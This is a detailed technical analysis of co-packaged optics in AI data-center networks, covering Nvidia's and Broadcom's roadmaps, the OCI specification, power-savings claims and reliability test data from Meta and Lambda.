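Nvidia presented its plans for co-packaged optics in scale-up networks at its GTC conference in March 2026. The table follows Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, which includes some of their own estimates. The number in each name is the number of GPU packages in the group.

| System | GPU generation | Racks | Links within a rack | Links between racks |
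|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Rubin and Rubin Ultra | 1 | copper | – |
| NVL144 | Rubin Ultra | 1 | copper | – |
| NVL288 | Rubin Ultra | 2 | copper | copper |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra | 8 | copper | co-packaged optics |
| NVL1152 | Feynman | 8 | probably copper | co-packaged optics |

In the NVL576, copper connects each GPU to switches in its own rack, and optical engines on the switches connect the racks. The GPU packages contain no optics, which avoids the problem of putting an optical engine next to a GPU. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to make only a small number of these systems, for testing.

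The design of the NVL1152 is less certain. Nvidia's technical blog described optical links between racks, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO". Patel and colleagues still expect copper inside each rack because of concerns about the cost, reliability and manufacturing difficulty of optical links.

By July, SemiAnalysis thought the plan had slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes problems with the large circuit board that carries the copper links in Kyber, the rack for the NVL144. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that joined two 72-GPU racks, after its largest customers objected. SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers, and did not expect a production-ready optical NVLink switch before the Feynman generation.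 Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", but gave no details.

If SemiAnalysis is right, the delay strengthens the argument that copper is nearing its limits, but it also means the optical replacement was not ready when Nvidia could have used it.

Nvidia plans to release Feynman in 2028 with an optical version of NVLink, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that bandwidth per rack will rise from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. The Blackwell figure counts both directions for 72 GPUs, at 7.2 terabits per second per GPU each way.

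In October 2026, Nvidia showed a prototype that moves the optical engine onto the interposer beside the processors. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it is meant for AI servers after 2028. As of December 2026, an operator who believes GPU links are the best place for co-packaged optics therefore can't start there with Nvidia's hardware. The operator can either buy scale-out switches now or wait.

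### A common specification for GPU links

Waiting may also give buyers more suppliers to choose from. In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI founded the Optical Compute Interconnect group (OCI MSA) to write an open specification for optical scale-up links. The group aims to create a supply chain with many vendors, according to its founding announcement, *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure*. An open specification would address the lack of common standards, which Yi and Wilkerson consider a barrier to adoption.

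In the first version of the specification, each direction has four wavelengths carrying about 50 Gb/s each, for a total of 200 Gb/s. According to Converge Digest's *OCI MSA Defines Silicon-Centric Optical PHY for AI Scale-Up*, the signal uses two brightness levels instead of the four in PAM4. Kohli and Teissier estimate that slower lanes with two levels save around 0.5 pJ per bit, partly by simplifying the SerDes.

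A second generation of OCI will carry 400 Gb/s in each direction over a single fiber, and the group sees a path to about 3.2 Tb/s per fiber, according to Particle.news' *Hyperscalers and Chipmakers Launch OCI MSA to Standardize Optical Links*. The specification covers pluggable modules and optics on the circuit board as well as co-packaged engines, so a company can support OCI without committing to co-packaging.

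OCI also weakens the argument that Nvidia's current switches are good practice for building links between GPUs. Spectrum-X engines send one 200 Gb/s PAM4 lane per fiber, while an OCI engine has to combine and separate four wavelengths. OCI engines will therefore need their own reliability tests, even if much of the manufacturing experience carries over.

### Which operators are holding back

Patel and colleagues wrote in January that Google was the most hesitant of the largest cloud companies about co-packaged optics, and that reliability was a "deal breaker" for it. They named no source, but Google's public statements make the claim plausible. Converge Digest reports that Ryohei Urata of Google said the suppliers who improve reliability fastest will win its orders. Google also connects its racks of AI chips through optical circuit switches, which redirect light without converting it to electricity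 and allow Google to route around faulty racks. TrendForce's *Google's Data Center Interconnect Architecture* treats these switches and fast optical modules as the core of Google's network.

This shows why Google might be cautious, but not that it has rejected co-packaged optics. Google is also not among OCI's founders or on Nvidia's lists of photonics customers. That is weak evidence of a rejection, because Google designs its own AI chips and may have less use for Nvidia's networks. SemiAnalysis's account remains unconfirmed.

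Microsoft has kept several options open. It helped found OCI in March and appeared among Nvidia's early photonics customers in August, but it has also publicly supported XPO, the pluggable format. Meta followed a similar course. Alduino expressed doubts in March, but Meta appeared on Nvidia's list in November. Alibaba prefers near-packaged optics for scale-up until 2028. Analysts expect demand for near-packaged products to last until the end of the decade (James, 2026, *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*).

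Amazon may be the clearest case of a large operator starting with links between its AI chips. Celestial AI, which develops optical interconnects, expects annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues believe most of this will come from a scale-up system for Amazon's Trainium 4 chips, but this is their inference, not an announcement by Amazon.

The firmest commitment to co-packaged optics is for links between racks. On 16 November, Lambda announced that Nvidia's photonics switches were connecting more than 10,000 GPUs at its campus in Quebec. Rojas reports that the companies call it the first large deployment to run production AI work. The deployment uses InfiniBand rather than Ethernet, and Lambda is much smaller than Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

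### The forecasts and the first year of shipments

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis sent its institutional clients a report warning of delays to co-packaged optics, based on conversations at the Computex trade show in Taipei. Shares in American optical companies fell, according to *SemiAnalysis 警告 CPO 推出時程恐延宕 光通訊慘綠* (TechNews, 2026). Liu (2026), in *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it*, attributes the concern to inconsistent manufacturing yields. *落地在即，CPO却被“泼冷水”？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, compares the report with other forecasts.

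| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | earlier scale-out forecasts too high | earlier scale-out forecasts too high | scale-up in volume in 2029 |
| Morgan Stanley | – | 6–7 million optical engines | stronger growth after 2028 |
| Citi | 5,000 switches | 209,000 switches | 691,000 switches in 2028 |
| LightCounting | limited deployment | high volume possible | over 10 million 3.2 Tb/s ports by 2029 |
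| Yole | – | – | large-scale deployment in 2028–2030 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the units. The single-chip Spectrum-X switch has 32 active engines, so 209,000 of them would contain 6.7 million engines, which is within Morgan Stanley's range. The same number of four-chip switches would contain almost 27 million. Citi's total also includes switches for scale-up networks, so any delay in optical NVLink could lower it.

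The forecasters agree more closely about 2026. The 5,000 switches Citi forecasts would be a large increase from about 300 in 2025, but a small part of the market. Lambda calculates that a network of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 Quantum-X switches. At that rate, 5,000 switches could connect about 240,000 GPUs, less than a fifth of the 1.3 million that Meta alone expected to have in 2025.

Public evidence accounts for only a small part of even Citi's total. Lambda's Quebec network probably contains a little over 200 switches, about 4% of that number. Other customers may have received many more, but Nvidia has not published shipment figures. The public evidence so far is consistent with SemiAnalysis's January forecast of limited adoption.

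Its warnings of delay apply less well to the Ethernet switches, because Nvidia kept to its schedule for them. In July, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, predicted that co-packaged optics would first appear in late 2028 and ramp up in 2029, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis创始人：CPO落地推迟至2029年*. He must have meant scale-up links, since Nvidia and Broadcom were already shipping scale-out switches.

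Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking, was more optimistic in an interview at Computex, before SemiAnalysis issued its June report. He said production would ramp up in the second half of 2026, starting with scale-out networks, and that scale-up would follow with Feynman. In *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*, Kim asked whether the technology would reach 10 to 20% of AI servers. Shainer expected adoption to begin but gave no percentage.

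Shainer would prefer to use co-packaged optics "everywhere that uses optical network". This suggests an answer to those who would start with links between GPUs. The links between racks already need optics, so co-packaging can reduce their power now. Most links between GPUs still run on copper, which uses less power than optics.

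## How much power the switches save

Nvidia's claim of five times better power efficiency is about right for the optics at a single port. The power saved amounts to 30 to 41% of a whole switch's power and about 2% of a whole cluster's, because the switch chips and the GPUs still use nearly as much power as before.

### At the port

Nvidia gives 25 W per port for pluggable transceivers and 5 W for co-packaged optics. In its January 2026 blog post, Nvidia gives these figures for a 1.6 Tb/s port, which works out to 15.6 and 3.1 pJ per bit.

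In 2025 Nvidia gave different figures, putting a pluggable interface at "often 30W" and a co-packaged one at as little as 9 W. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025) attributes 20 W of the pluggable module's power to its DSP and 10 W to its laser, while the co-packaged version used 7 W for the optical engine and 2 W for the laser. The ratio between the totals is 3.3, slightly less than the 3.5 Nvidia advertised. DatacenterDynamics pointed out at the time that Nvidia provided no benchmarks.

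Nvidia has since lowered both power figures. The lower baseline alone would have cut the ratio to 2.8, so the whole improvement comes from the co-packaged figure, which fell from 9 W to 5 W. Nvidia attributes the fivefold gain to removing the DSP, but the 2025 design had no DSP either, so its removal doesn't explain the improvement over that design.

Reported power savings are proportionally smaller for other co-packaged hardware. Broadcom told Laser Focus World that its Bailly switch uses 5.5 W per 800 Gb/s, compared with 14 to 16 W for a pluggable module. Patel and colleagues report similar measurements by Meta on the same hardware, along with their own estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switch. The table gives all figures per 1.6 Tb/s, doubling those reported for 800 Gb/s.

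| Co-packaged hardware | Source of the figures | Pluggable | Co-packaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics | Nvidia, 2026 | 25 W | 5 W | 5.0 |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X and Quantum-X | Nvidia, 2025 | 30 W | 9 W | 3.3 |
| Nvidia Quantum-X Q3450-LD | Patel and colleagues | 32–34 W | 8–10 W | about 3.7 |
| Broadcom Bailly | Meta | 30 W | 10.8 W | 2.8 |
| Broadcom Bailly | Broadcom | 28–32 W | 11 W | 2.5–2.9 |

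Meta's result is the most credible because Meta buys optics rather than selling them. Converge Digest reports that the company ran co-packaged and pluggable systems side by side and found that the co-packaged ones used roughly 65% less power. But Meta tested Broadcom's Bailly, which has slower lanes and a different type of modulator from Nvidia's switches. The test is good evidence that co-packaging can cut the power of the optics by about two-thirds, and weaker evidence for the 80% that Nvidia claims. According to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), Broadcom's newer Davisson uses about 7 W per 1.6 Tb/s, which is closer to Nvidia's figure.

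Nvidia's 25 W baseline is the lowest in the table, so its claim doesn't rely on a comparison with an unusually inefficient module. The saving is smaller for a buyer who would otherwise choose a more efficient one. Nvidia's 5 W is a quarter of Semtech's target for the next fully retimed pluggable modules (20 W), about a third of its target for transmit-retimed ones (16 W) and half its target for linear ones (10 W).

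### In the whole switch

Nvidia's hardware manual gives typical power for the SN6810-LD, which has co-packaged optics, and for the nearly identical SN6600-LD, which uses pluggable modules. It also covers the air-cooled SN6600 and the four-chip SN6800-LD.

| Switch | Optics | Cooling and power supply | Typical power | Saving with the SN6810-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN6600 | fully retimed | air, AC | 3.94 kW | 50% |
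| SN6600 | transmit-retimed | air, AC | 3.20 kW | 39% |
| SN6600-LD | fully retimed | liquid, DC | 3.30 kW | 41% |
| SN6600-LD | transmit-retimed | liquid, DC | 2.79 kW | 30% |
| SN6810-LD | co-packaged | liquid, DC | 1.96 kW | – |
| SN6800-LD | co-packaged | liquid, DC | 8.30 kW (2.08 kW per chip) | – |

The SN6600-LD is the fairest comparison for the SN6810-LD because it has the same chip, cooling and power supply. Co-packaged optics save 1.34 kW compared with fully retimed modules and 0.83 kW compared with transmit-retimed ones. The 1.34 kW saving works out to 21 W for each of the 64 modules, close to the 20 W difference per port that Nvidia claims.

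The manual's other numbers are also consistent with this. Changing from fully retimed to transmit-retimed modules saves 510 W, or 8 W per module. Semtech gives 23 to 25 W for current fully retimed modules and about 16 W for transmit-retimed ones, a difference of 7 to 9 W. If the 64 fully retimed modules use 25 W each, they account for 1.6 kW of the SN6600-LD's 3.3 kW, leaving 1.7 kW for the switch chip, the control processor and other parts. Even optics that used no power would therefore save only 48%.

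The optics may use more than 5 W despite the agreement, because the total for the SN6810-LD includes its external lasers but also reflects any power that the SerDes saves by driving a shorter path. Kohli and Teissier's figures suggest that this saving could be as much as 5.6 W per 1.6 Tb/s. In that case the engines and lasers would use nearly 10 W, in line with the estimate for Quantum-X, but the SerDes saving would offset the extra power and leave the switch's total unchanged.

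Comparing the SN6810-LD with the air-cooled SN6600 raises the saving to 50%, but almost a third of that is unrelated to optics. With the same fully retimed modules, the air-cooled switch uses 640 W more than the liquid-cooled one, mainly for its fans and for converting AC to DC. Some of this power is still used elsewhere in a liquid-cooled rack, which needs pumps and AC-to-DC converters for its busbar.

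Nvidia doesn't list a power figure for linear modules. If each used 10 W, which is Semtech's target, 64 of them would reduce the SN6600-LD's power to about 2.3 kW, assuming its SerDes used no more power than before. Co-packaged optics would then save a further 16%. Bernadskiy and colleagues find an even smaller difference between co-packaged and linear pluggable optics when the wiring has to fan out widely from the edge of the chip to reach the optical engines. The signal weakens in that wiring and the SerDes uses more power to compensate, so the total is close to that of linear pluggable optics.

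The four-chip SN6800-LD uses 6% more power than four SN6810-LDs. It still saves 37% compared with four SN6600-LDs that have fully retimed modules.

Published savings for Broadcom's Bailly are in the same range. Broadcom claimed a 30% reduction in system power, while Converge Digest gives more than 40% for the switch that Micas built around the device. An estimate from component power is closer to the lower figure. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* cites 913 W for a switch with the same Broadcom chip and no optics. Adding 64 pluggable modules of 14 to 16 W each brings the total to between 1.8 and 1.9 kW, and replacing each module with 5.5 W optics would save 30 to 35%. A saving of more than 40% would also need lower fan power, a more efficient SerDes or a less efficient baseline switch.

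### Across the network

Because the servers keep their pluggable transceivers, the optics of the whole network can't become five times as efficient.

In a two-layer network, each GPU has three 800 Gb/s ports on switches and one on its network card. The switch optics use 25 W per 1.6 Tb/s and the module in the server uses about 16 W, for a total of 54 W per GPU. Co-packaged switches reduce this to 24 W, a factor of 2.3. In a three-layer network, which has five switch ports per GPU, they reduce it from 79 W to 29 W, a factor of 2.8. The server modules use most of the remaining power. Replacing them with linear modules, at perhaps 5 W each, would bring the total reduction in the two-layer network to a factor of about 4.

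Patel and colleagues modeled the effect on a complete cluster of GB300 racks with a three-layer InfiniBand network. Networking accounts for 9% of the cluster's power, and transceivers account for 45% of that, or about 4% of the total. The back-end network, which joins the GPUs, uses 86% of networking power. The rest goes mainly to the front-end network, which connects the cluster to storage and users.

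| Change from fully retimed modules and three layers | Saving in network power | Saving in cluster power |
|---|---|---|
| Linear modules, three layers | 16% | 1.4% |
| Co-packaged switches, three layers | 23% | 2% |
| Co-packaged switches, two layers | 48% | 4% |

In a three-layer network, co-packaged switches cut transceiver power by 84%. The switches themselves use 23% more power because they contain the optics, which reduces the overall saving. In a 435 MW cluster, the difference in power use between linear modules and co-packaged switches is less than 3 MW.

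The estimated saving from co-packaged switches may be too high. Patel and colleagues attribute the remaining transceiver power, about 1,000 W per 72-GPU rack, to the front-end network alone. This suggests their model also removes the servers' back-end modules, which Nvidia's switches do not replace. Seventy-two such modules would use about 1.2 kW. Adding them back would reduce the saving to about 15% of network power, or 1.3% of cluster power, which is roughly what linear modules throughout the back-end network would save.

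### How much of the saving comes from removing a layer

The 4% saving comes from both new optics and one fewer layer of switches. An operator can also remove that layer by splitting the ports of pluggable switches into 200 Gb/s lanes, without using co-packaged optics. Nvidia's figures for typical power make it possible to separate the two effects for a network of 131,072 GPUs, each with an 800 Gb/s connection. The totals below cover the switches and their optics but not the modules in the servers.

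| Switch | Three layers, 5,120 switches | Two layers, 3,072 switches |
|---|---|---|
| SN6600-LD, fully retimed modules | 16.9 MW | 10.1 MW |
| SN6600-LD, transmit-retimed modules | 14.3 MW | 8.6 MW |
| SN6810-LD, co-packaged | 10.0 MW | 6.0 MW |

Removing a layer and changing to co-packaged optics saves 10.9 MW. Removing the layer but keeping fully retimed modules saves 6.8 MW, about the same as keeping three layers and changing to co-packaged optics. With two layers, co-packaged optics save 4.1 MW compared with fully retimed modules and 2.6 MW compared with transmit-retimed modules.

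These savings are small compared with the power the GPU racks use. Nvidia had not published a rack power figure for the Vera Rubin NVL72 when *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* appeared in November 2026. The paper uses a SemiAnalysis estimate of 220 kW, or about 3.1 kW per GPU. At that rate, the racks for 131,072 GPUs would need 400 MW, and saving 4.1 MW in a two-layer network would reduce the total by 1%. If each GPU had 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, the network would be twice as large and the saving would be about 2%.

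### Lambda's extra GPUs

Lambda expects a larger gain from its Quantum-X switches. In a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, using 216 of these switches would free 658 kW. Lambda calculates that this would power 470 more GPUs, but at the full system's 2,175 W per GPU, it would power about 300.

The 658 kW figure is itself doubtful. Lambda assumes that each co-packaged switch saves 3.05 kW over the switch it replaces, which has 72 modules of 1.6 Tb/s. That is 42 W per module, more than an entire module uses, so some of the saving must come from something other than the optics.

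Nvidia's manual for its Quantum switches shows where Lambda's saving probably comes from. Lambda's 7.0 kW for a "standard switch" matches the maximum rating of the Q3400-RA, which is air-cooled and runs on AC power. The co-packaged Q3450-LD runs on DC and, according to Nvidia's datasheet, is 85% liquid-cooled. Nvidia rates it at a maximum of 4.3 kW, but Lambda uses a figure of 3.95 kW. The manual also covers the Q3401-RD, an air-cooled pluggable switch that runs on DC, so the saving can be split into three parts.

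| Part of the difference | Power |
|---|---|
| AC to DC supply, both switches air-cooled and pluggable (7,000 to 6,327 W) | 673 W |
| Air-cooled and pluggable to mostly liquid-cooled and co-packaged, both on DC (6,327 to 4,300 W) | 2,027 W |
| Nvidia's maximum for the co-packaged switch to Lambda's lower figure (4,300 to 3,950 W) | 350 W |
| Total | 3,050 W |

Only the middle part includes the optics, and it also includes the fans. Nvidia claims that its Ethernet switches save 20 W per module. At that rate, the optics would account for 1.44 kW per switch, a little less than half of Lambda's figure. Nvidia's Q3300-LD, a liquid-cooled InfiniBand switch with 72 pluggable modules, would be a better baseline, but the datasheet gives no power figure for it.

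The table recalculates Lambda's results with 2,175 W per GPU and then with the smaller saving of 1.44 kW per switch.

| GPUs in the cluster | Extra GPUs, by Lambda's count | At 2,175 W per GPU | Also counting only the optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 26 | 17 | 8 |
| 4,608 | 217 | 140 | 66 |
| 10,368 | 470 | 303 | 143 |
| 41,472 | 3,137 | 2,019 | 953 |

On this basis, the 10,368-GPU cluster gains 1.4% more GPUs instead of the 4.5% that Lambda's table implies. The largest cluster gains 2.3%, because it has a third layer of switches.

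Lambda had some reason to use a maximum rating, because operators have to reserve enough power for the most that equipment might draw. Replacing a switch rated at 7.0 kW with one rated at 4.3 kW therefore frees 2.7 kW of reserved capacity, even if the average saving is smaller. But an operator that already has liquid cooling and DC power for its GPU racks could get part of that reduction by buying a switch with pluggable optics that is designed to use both.

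Lambda's working cluster in Quebec is almost exactly this size, but Lambda's table multiplies the number of switches by a fixed saving per switch instead of using measurements from that cluster. Comparing the metered power of the switches there with that of liquid-cooled pluggable switches in a similar cluster would settle much of the question for InfiniBand.

### Tens of megawatts

When Nvidia introduced the switches in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they could save "tens of megawatts" in a data center. He based this on six transceivers per GPU at 30 W each, which comes to 180 W per GPU and 180 MW for a million GPUs, as recorded in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*.

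Huang's total of 180 W per GPU is about twice as high as it should be for GPUs with 800 Gb/s connections. The 30 W module carries 1.6 Tb/s and serves two ports, so the five switch ports per GPU in a three-layer network need only two and a half modules. Adding one 800 Gb/s module in the server brings the total to about 92 W per GPU, close to the 85 W that Patel and colleagues' estimate implies. Huang's figure would be right if each GPU had a 1.6 Tb/s connection.

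Another Nvidia presentation from the same week used a lower figure. The Next Platform describes a chart by Ian Buck, head of Nvidia's hyperscale and high-performance computing business, in which 2.4 million transceivers for 400,000 GPUs use 40 MW. The article notes that 2.4 million modules at 30 W would use 72 MW, and suggests that the chart may refer to 800 Gb/s modules. This is very likely, because 40 MW across 2.4 million transceivers is 16.7 W each, the usual power of an 800 Gb/s module.

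Huang's claimed saving is still reasonable for the largest sites. If co-packaged switches save 20 W per 1.6 Tb/s module, they save 50 W per GPU in a three-layer network.

| GPUs | Site power at 2,175 W per GPU | Saving from co-packaged switches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 435 MW | 10 MW |
| 400,000 | 870 MW | 20 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 2,175 MW | 50 MW |

A site therefore needs about 400,000 GPUs to save 20 MW. Huang also used the example of saving 60 MW, which would require a site with 1.2 million GPUs, and compared it with the power of 100 Rubin Ultra racks at 600 kW each. The saving is only 2.3% of the site's power at every size in the table.

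In its Hot Chips slides, Nvidia claims "~3X the GPUs at ISO Power", meaning at equal power. The chart concerns the power used by the network's optics, so the claim means that the same power budget for optics could connect about three times as many GPUs. The data center would still need nearly three times as much electricity to run them.

### When a few percent is worth having

An operator that can buy as much electricity as it wants gets a slightly lower bill. The 311 kW saved by the optics alone in the 10,368-GPU cluster comes to 2.7 GWh a year out of about 198 GWh.

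Saving power is worth more where the grid connection limits the size of the site, because the operator can use the saved power to run more GPUs and sell or use their output. But operators add GPUs in racks, and a GB300 rack with its share of the network needs about 157 kW. The 311 kW saved would power two more racks. In a two-layer network, the optics save about 30 W per GPU, so a cluster needs more than 5,000 GPUs to save enough power for one more rack. The 576-GPU cluster in Lambda's example would save only 17 kW, too little to add a rack.

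A saving of a few percent is also within the uncertainty of a site's power plan. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* compares SemiAnalysis's figure of 220 kW for a Vera Rubin rack with a server maker's reference design that allows for 227 kW of cooling. The two differ by 3%, which is more than co-packaged optics would save in the three-layer GB300 cluster. An operator that keeps a safety margin of several percent may never use the saved power for more GPUs unless it measures its actual consumption and runs the site closer to its power limit.

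This is easier at very large sites, where the saving is enough for dozens of racks and the operator can afford to manage power closely. In March 2026, Drew Alduino of Meta said that networking uses a small percentage of total power, but that small gains add up to large amounts across several gigawatts, according to Converge Digest. It is also easier at new sites, because their designers can provide floor space, cooling and power connections for the extra racks from the start. In Fierce Network's *Optics, not GPUs, are Nvidia's big GTC news*, Paul Nicholson of the research firm IDC says that customers may buy Nvidia's switches for new AI sites, and that elsewhere the choice will depend on cost or on whether they need the extra computing density.

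## Whether the network stays up longer

The optics in co-packaged switches probably fail less often than pluggable transceivers. In the most detailed public test so far, Meta found that links through Broadcom's Bailly switch ran nearly five times longer between failures. Nvidia's announcements include no comparable test of its own switches. But a failure inside a co-packaged switch can be much harder to repair. The newest AI networks can also route around most bad links, whatever optics they use.

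### Failures, blast radius and repair time

Uptime depends on how often links fail, how many connections each failure takes out (its blast radius) and how long the repair takes. Drew Alduino of Meta breaks the problem down similarly, according to Converge Digest. A failed pluggable transceiver might take down one link, which a scale-out network can easily route around. A failure in co-packaged optics could disable several ports, and Alduino asks whether it could take down a whole switch.

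The port-hours lost equal the number of failures times the blast radius times the repair time. Each port loses very little time, since one that fails once in 550,000 hours and takes four hours to repair works 99.9993% of the time.

Training jobs are disrupted far more than that percentage suggests, because thousands of GPUs work in lockstep and one broken connection can make all of them wait. The number of interruptions therefore matters more for training than the hours lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. That count covers all causes, including many that better optics would not prevent.

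Most optical interruptions are probably link flaps rather than hard failures, in which a part permanently stops working. Borrill reproduces an industry slide that gives planning assumptions rather than measured rates: one hard failure per 10 million hours for each optical module, and one flap per 300,000 hours. In Lambda's example network of 786,432 transceivers, these rates would produce a hard failure every 13 hours and a flap every 23 minutes.

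Dust is one cause of flaps. Kohli and Teissier explain that in a pluggable module, a particle can drift through a gap that light crosses and briefly block some of the light. Dust can also settle on the fiber connectors, which co-packaged switches still have on their front panels.

### Meta's tests of Broadcom's switches

Meta tested 15 Bailly switches in a lab at high temperature. Each switch has 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, so every hour of testing adds 1,920 port-hours. Reports often call these "device-hours" or just "hours", which makes the test sound much longer than it was.

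The first published results cover 1.05 million port-hours over about 23 days. Broadcom announced that no link flapped during that period, and Patel and colleagues add that error correction never failed to repair a block of data. The code can fix up to 15 wrong symbols in a block, and Meta recorded more than 10 in a block only once. This suggests that the links usually had some margin left, which the absence of failures alone would not show.

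Meta later presented results for 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days with all 15 switches running. The first 4 million port-hours had no uncorrectable blocks. Over the whole test, the co-packaged optics had a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 2.6 million hours. For the pluggable modules, it was between 0.5 and 1 million hours, with a global figure of 550,000. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* reproduces Broadcom's slides, which give a slightly lower co-packaged figure of 2.5 million hours.

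The switch maker Micas has reported 4 million port-hours without a link flap on its Bailly-based switch. The hours came from trials with large cloud companies and equipment makers, according to Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours*. Some of them may also be counted in Meta's total, so the Micas result may not be independent evidence.

By March 2026, Meta had passed 50 million device-hours on what it calls its Phase 2 systems. According to Converge Digest, Alduino said the early data still showed better reliability than pluggable modules, but that Meta needed longer-term results before it could state a mean time between failures with confidence. A newsletter that user nl reposted on the SemiWiki forum puts the total at 90 million hours, but this is unconfirmed.

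The number of failures in those 50 million hours would be more useful than the total. If the MTBF is still 2.6 million hours, Meta should have seen about 19 failures. That many failures would put the true MTBF between about 1.7 and 4.4 million hours with 95% confidence, a much narrower range than the earlier data allow.

### How much the results prove

If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*M*), where *M* is the true MTBF. Setting that chance to 5% gives *M* ≈ *T*/3. A test with no failures in 1.05 million hours therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the MTBF is above 350,000 hours, which is also true of pluggable modules.

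The table compares this result with the longer runs. The last column gives the chance of a result at least as good if co-packaged links had the same 550,000-hour MTBF as pluggable ones.

| Result for Bailly | Port-hours | Events | MTBF, 95% lower limit | Chance if no better than pluggable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1.05 million | 0 | 0.35 million hours | 15% |
| No uncorrectable blocks | 4 million | 0 | 1.3 million hours | 0.07% |
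| MTBF of 2.6 million hours | 15 million | about 6 | 1.3 million hours | 0.0001% |

The widely advertised million flap-free hours are therefore weak evidence, because optics no better than pluggable modules would match that result about one time in seven. The 15-million-hour result is much stronger evidence, although it includes only about six failures (15 ÷ 2.6 = 5.8). With so few failures, the true MTBF could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours.

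The figure for pluggable modules may be less certain than the one for co-packaged optics. Meta ran its pluggable modules for only about 2 million hours in the side-by-side test, which would mean about four failures at a rate of one per 550,000 hours. Four failures in 2 million hours is five times the rate of six in 15 million, but the 95% range for that ratio runs from barely above 1 to about 21. The word "global" suggests that Meta took the 550,000-hour figure from its wider fleet. That would make the figure more precise, but those modules would have worked under different conditions from the switches in the lab.

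These calculations also treat every port as independent. The 15 switches contain only 120 optical engines, and a manufacturing fault could affect many ports at once. An 11-month test can't show whether parts wear out after three or four years. An MTBF of 2.6 million hours (almost 300 years) describes the failure rate during the test, not how long a port will last.

Patel and colleagues doubt that a lab can reproduce the conditions of thousands of switches in daily use. Temperatures may vary more in a working data center, and nobody yet knows how much trouble dust inside the chassis will cause. The test also provides only indirect evidence about Nvidia's switches, because they have faster lanes and more temperature-sensitive modulators than Bailly.

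### Failures per day in a large cluster

A three-layer network of 131,072 GPUs has 655,360 switch ports of 800 Gb/s, which is equivalent to 1,310,720 of the 400 Gb/s ports that Meta uses as its unit. At one failure per 2.6 million port-hours, co-packaged switches would have about 12 failures a day across the network.

The published accounts do not make clear whether Meta's 550,000-hour figure for pluggable switches refers to a single port or a whole module. Each 2xFR4 module that Meta used for comparison holds two 400 Gb/s ports.

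| Failures per day, 131,072 GPUs | If 550,000 hours is per 400 Gb/s port | If it is per 800 Gb/s module |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable optics in the switches | 57 | 29 |
| Co-packaged optics in the switches | 12 | 12 |
| Pluggable modules in the servers | 11 | 6 |
| Whole network, pluggable switches | 69 | 34 |
| Whole network, co-packaged switches | 24 | 18 |

Co-packaged optics fail 4.7 times less often on the first reading and 2.4 times less often on the second. The improvement for the whole network is smaller, 2.9 or 1.9 times, because the servers keep their pluggable modules. An operator could also cut the failures in the switches by 40% without changing the optics, by splitting the ports and removing a layer.

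Kohli and Teissier describe Meta's result as a fivefold gain in the time between link failures. The 550,000-hour figure is much closer to the slide's assumption for flaps than for hard failures, so Meta's figures probably include interruptions that needed no replacement part. Alduino considers this broader measure more useful because firmware, control logic and brief link resets can also stop a training job.

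### Lambda's 10,000-GPU cluster

Lambda's Quebec cluster, which uses the Quantum-X InfiniBand model, is the largest public installation of Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Before announcing the cluster in November 2026, Lambda compared the switches with conventional pluggable optics at the scale of a rack, a scalable unit (Lambda's term for a larger group of racks), and a pod.

| Measure | Result with co-packaged optics |
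|---|---|
| Throughput | identical |
| Latency, rack | 3.8% lower |
| Latency, pod | 10.1% lower |
| Median temperature of the optics | 36°C, compared with 51°C |
| Signal integrity | "more stable", with no number |
| Interruptions or failures | no figures |

The lower latency makes sense, since every DSP adds a small delay and data crosses more of them on a longer route. Lower latency can make a job run faster, but it doesn't directly affect how often the job stops.

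The temperature difference is more relevant, because optical parts age faster when they are hot. A common rule of thumb is that failure rates double with every 10°C rise, so parts that run 15°C cooler would fail about 2.8 times less often. In its announcement, Lambda attributes a much larger gain, "up to 15x higher reliability", to cooler, more stable optics.

Some of the temperature reduction may also come from liquid cooling rather than co-packaging. The Quantum-X switch is liquid-cooled, and Lambda does not say whether its pluggable switches were. Arista expects liquid cooling to lower temperatures in its pluggable XPO modules by 20 to 25°C, more than the difference Lambda measured.

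Lambda could provide much better evidence from its normal operations. According to its planning figures, a cluster of this size needs 216 switches, which have a total of 31,104 ports of 800 Gb/s. If each is counted as two 400 Gb/s ports, they accumulate about 45 million port-hours a month, three times the total in Meta's 2025 results.

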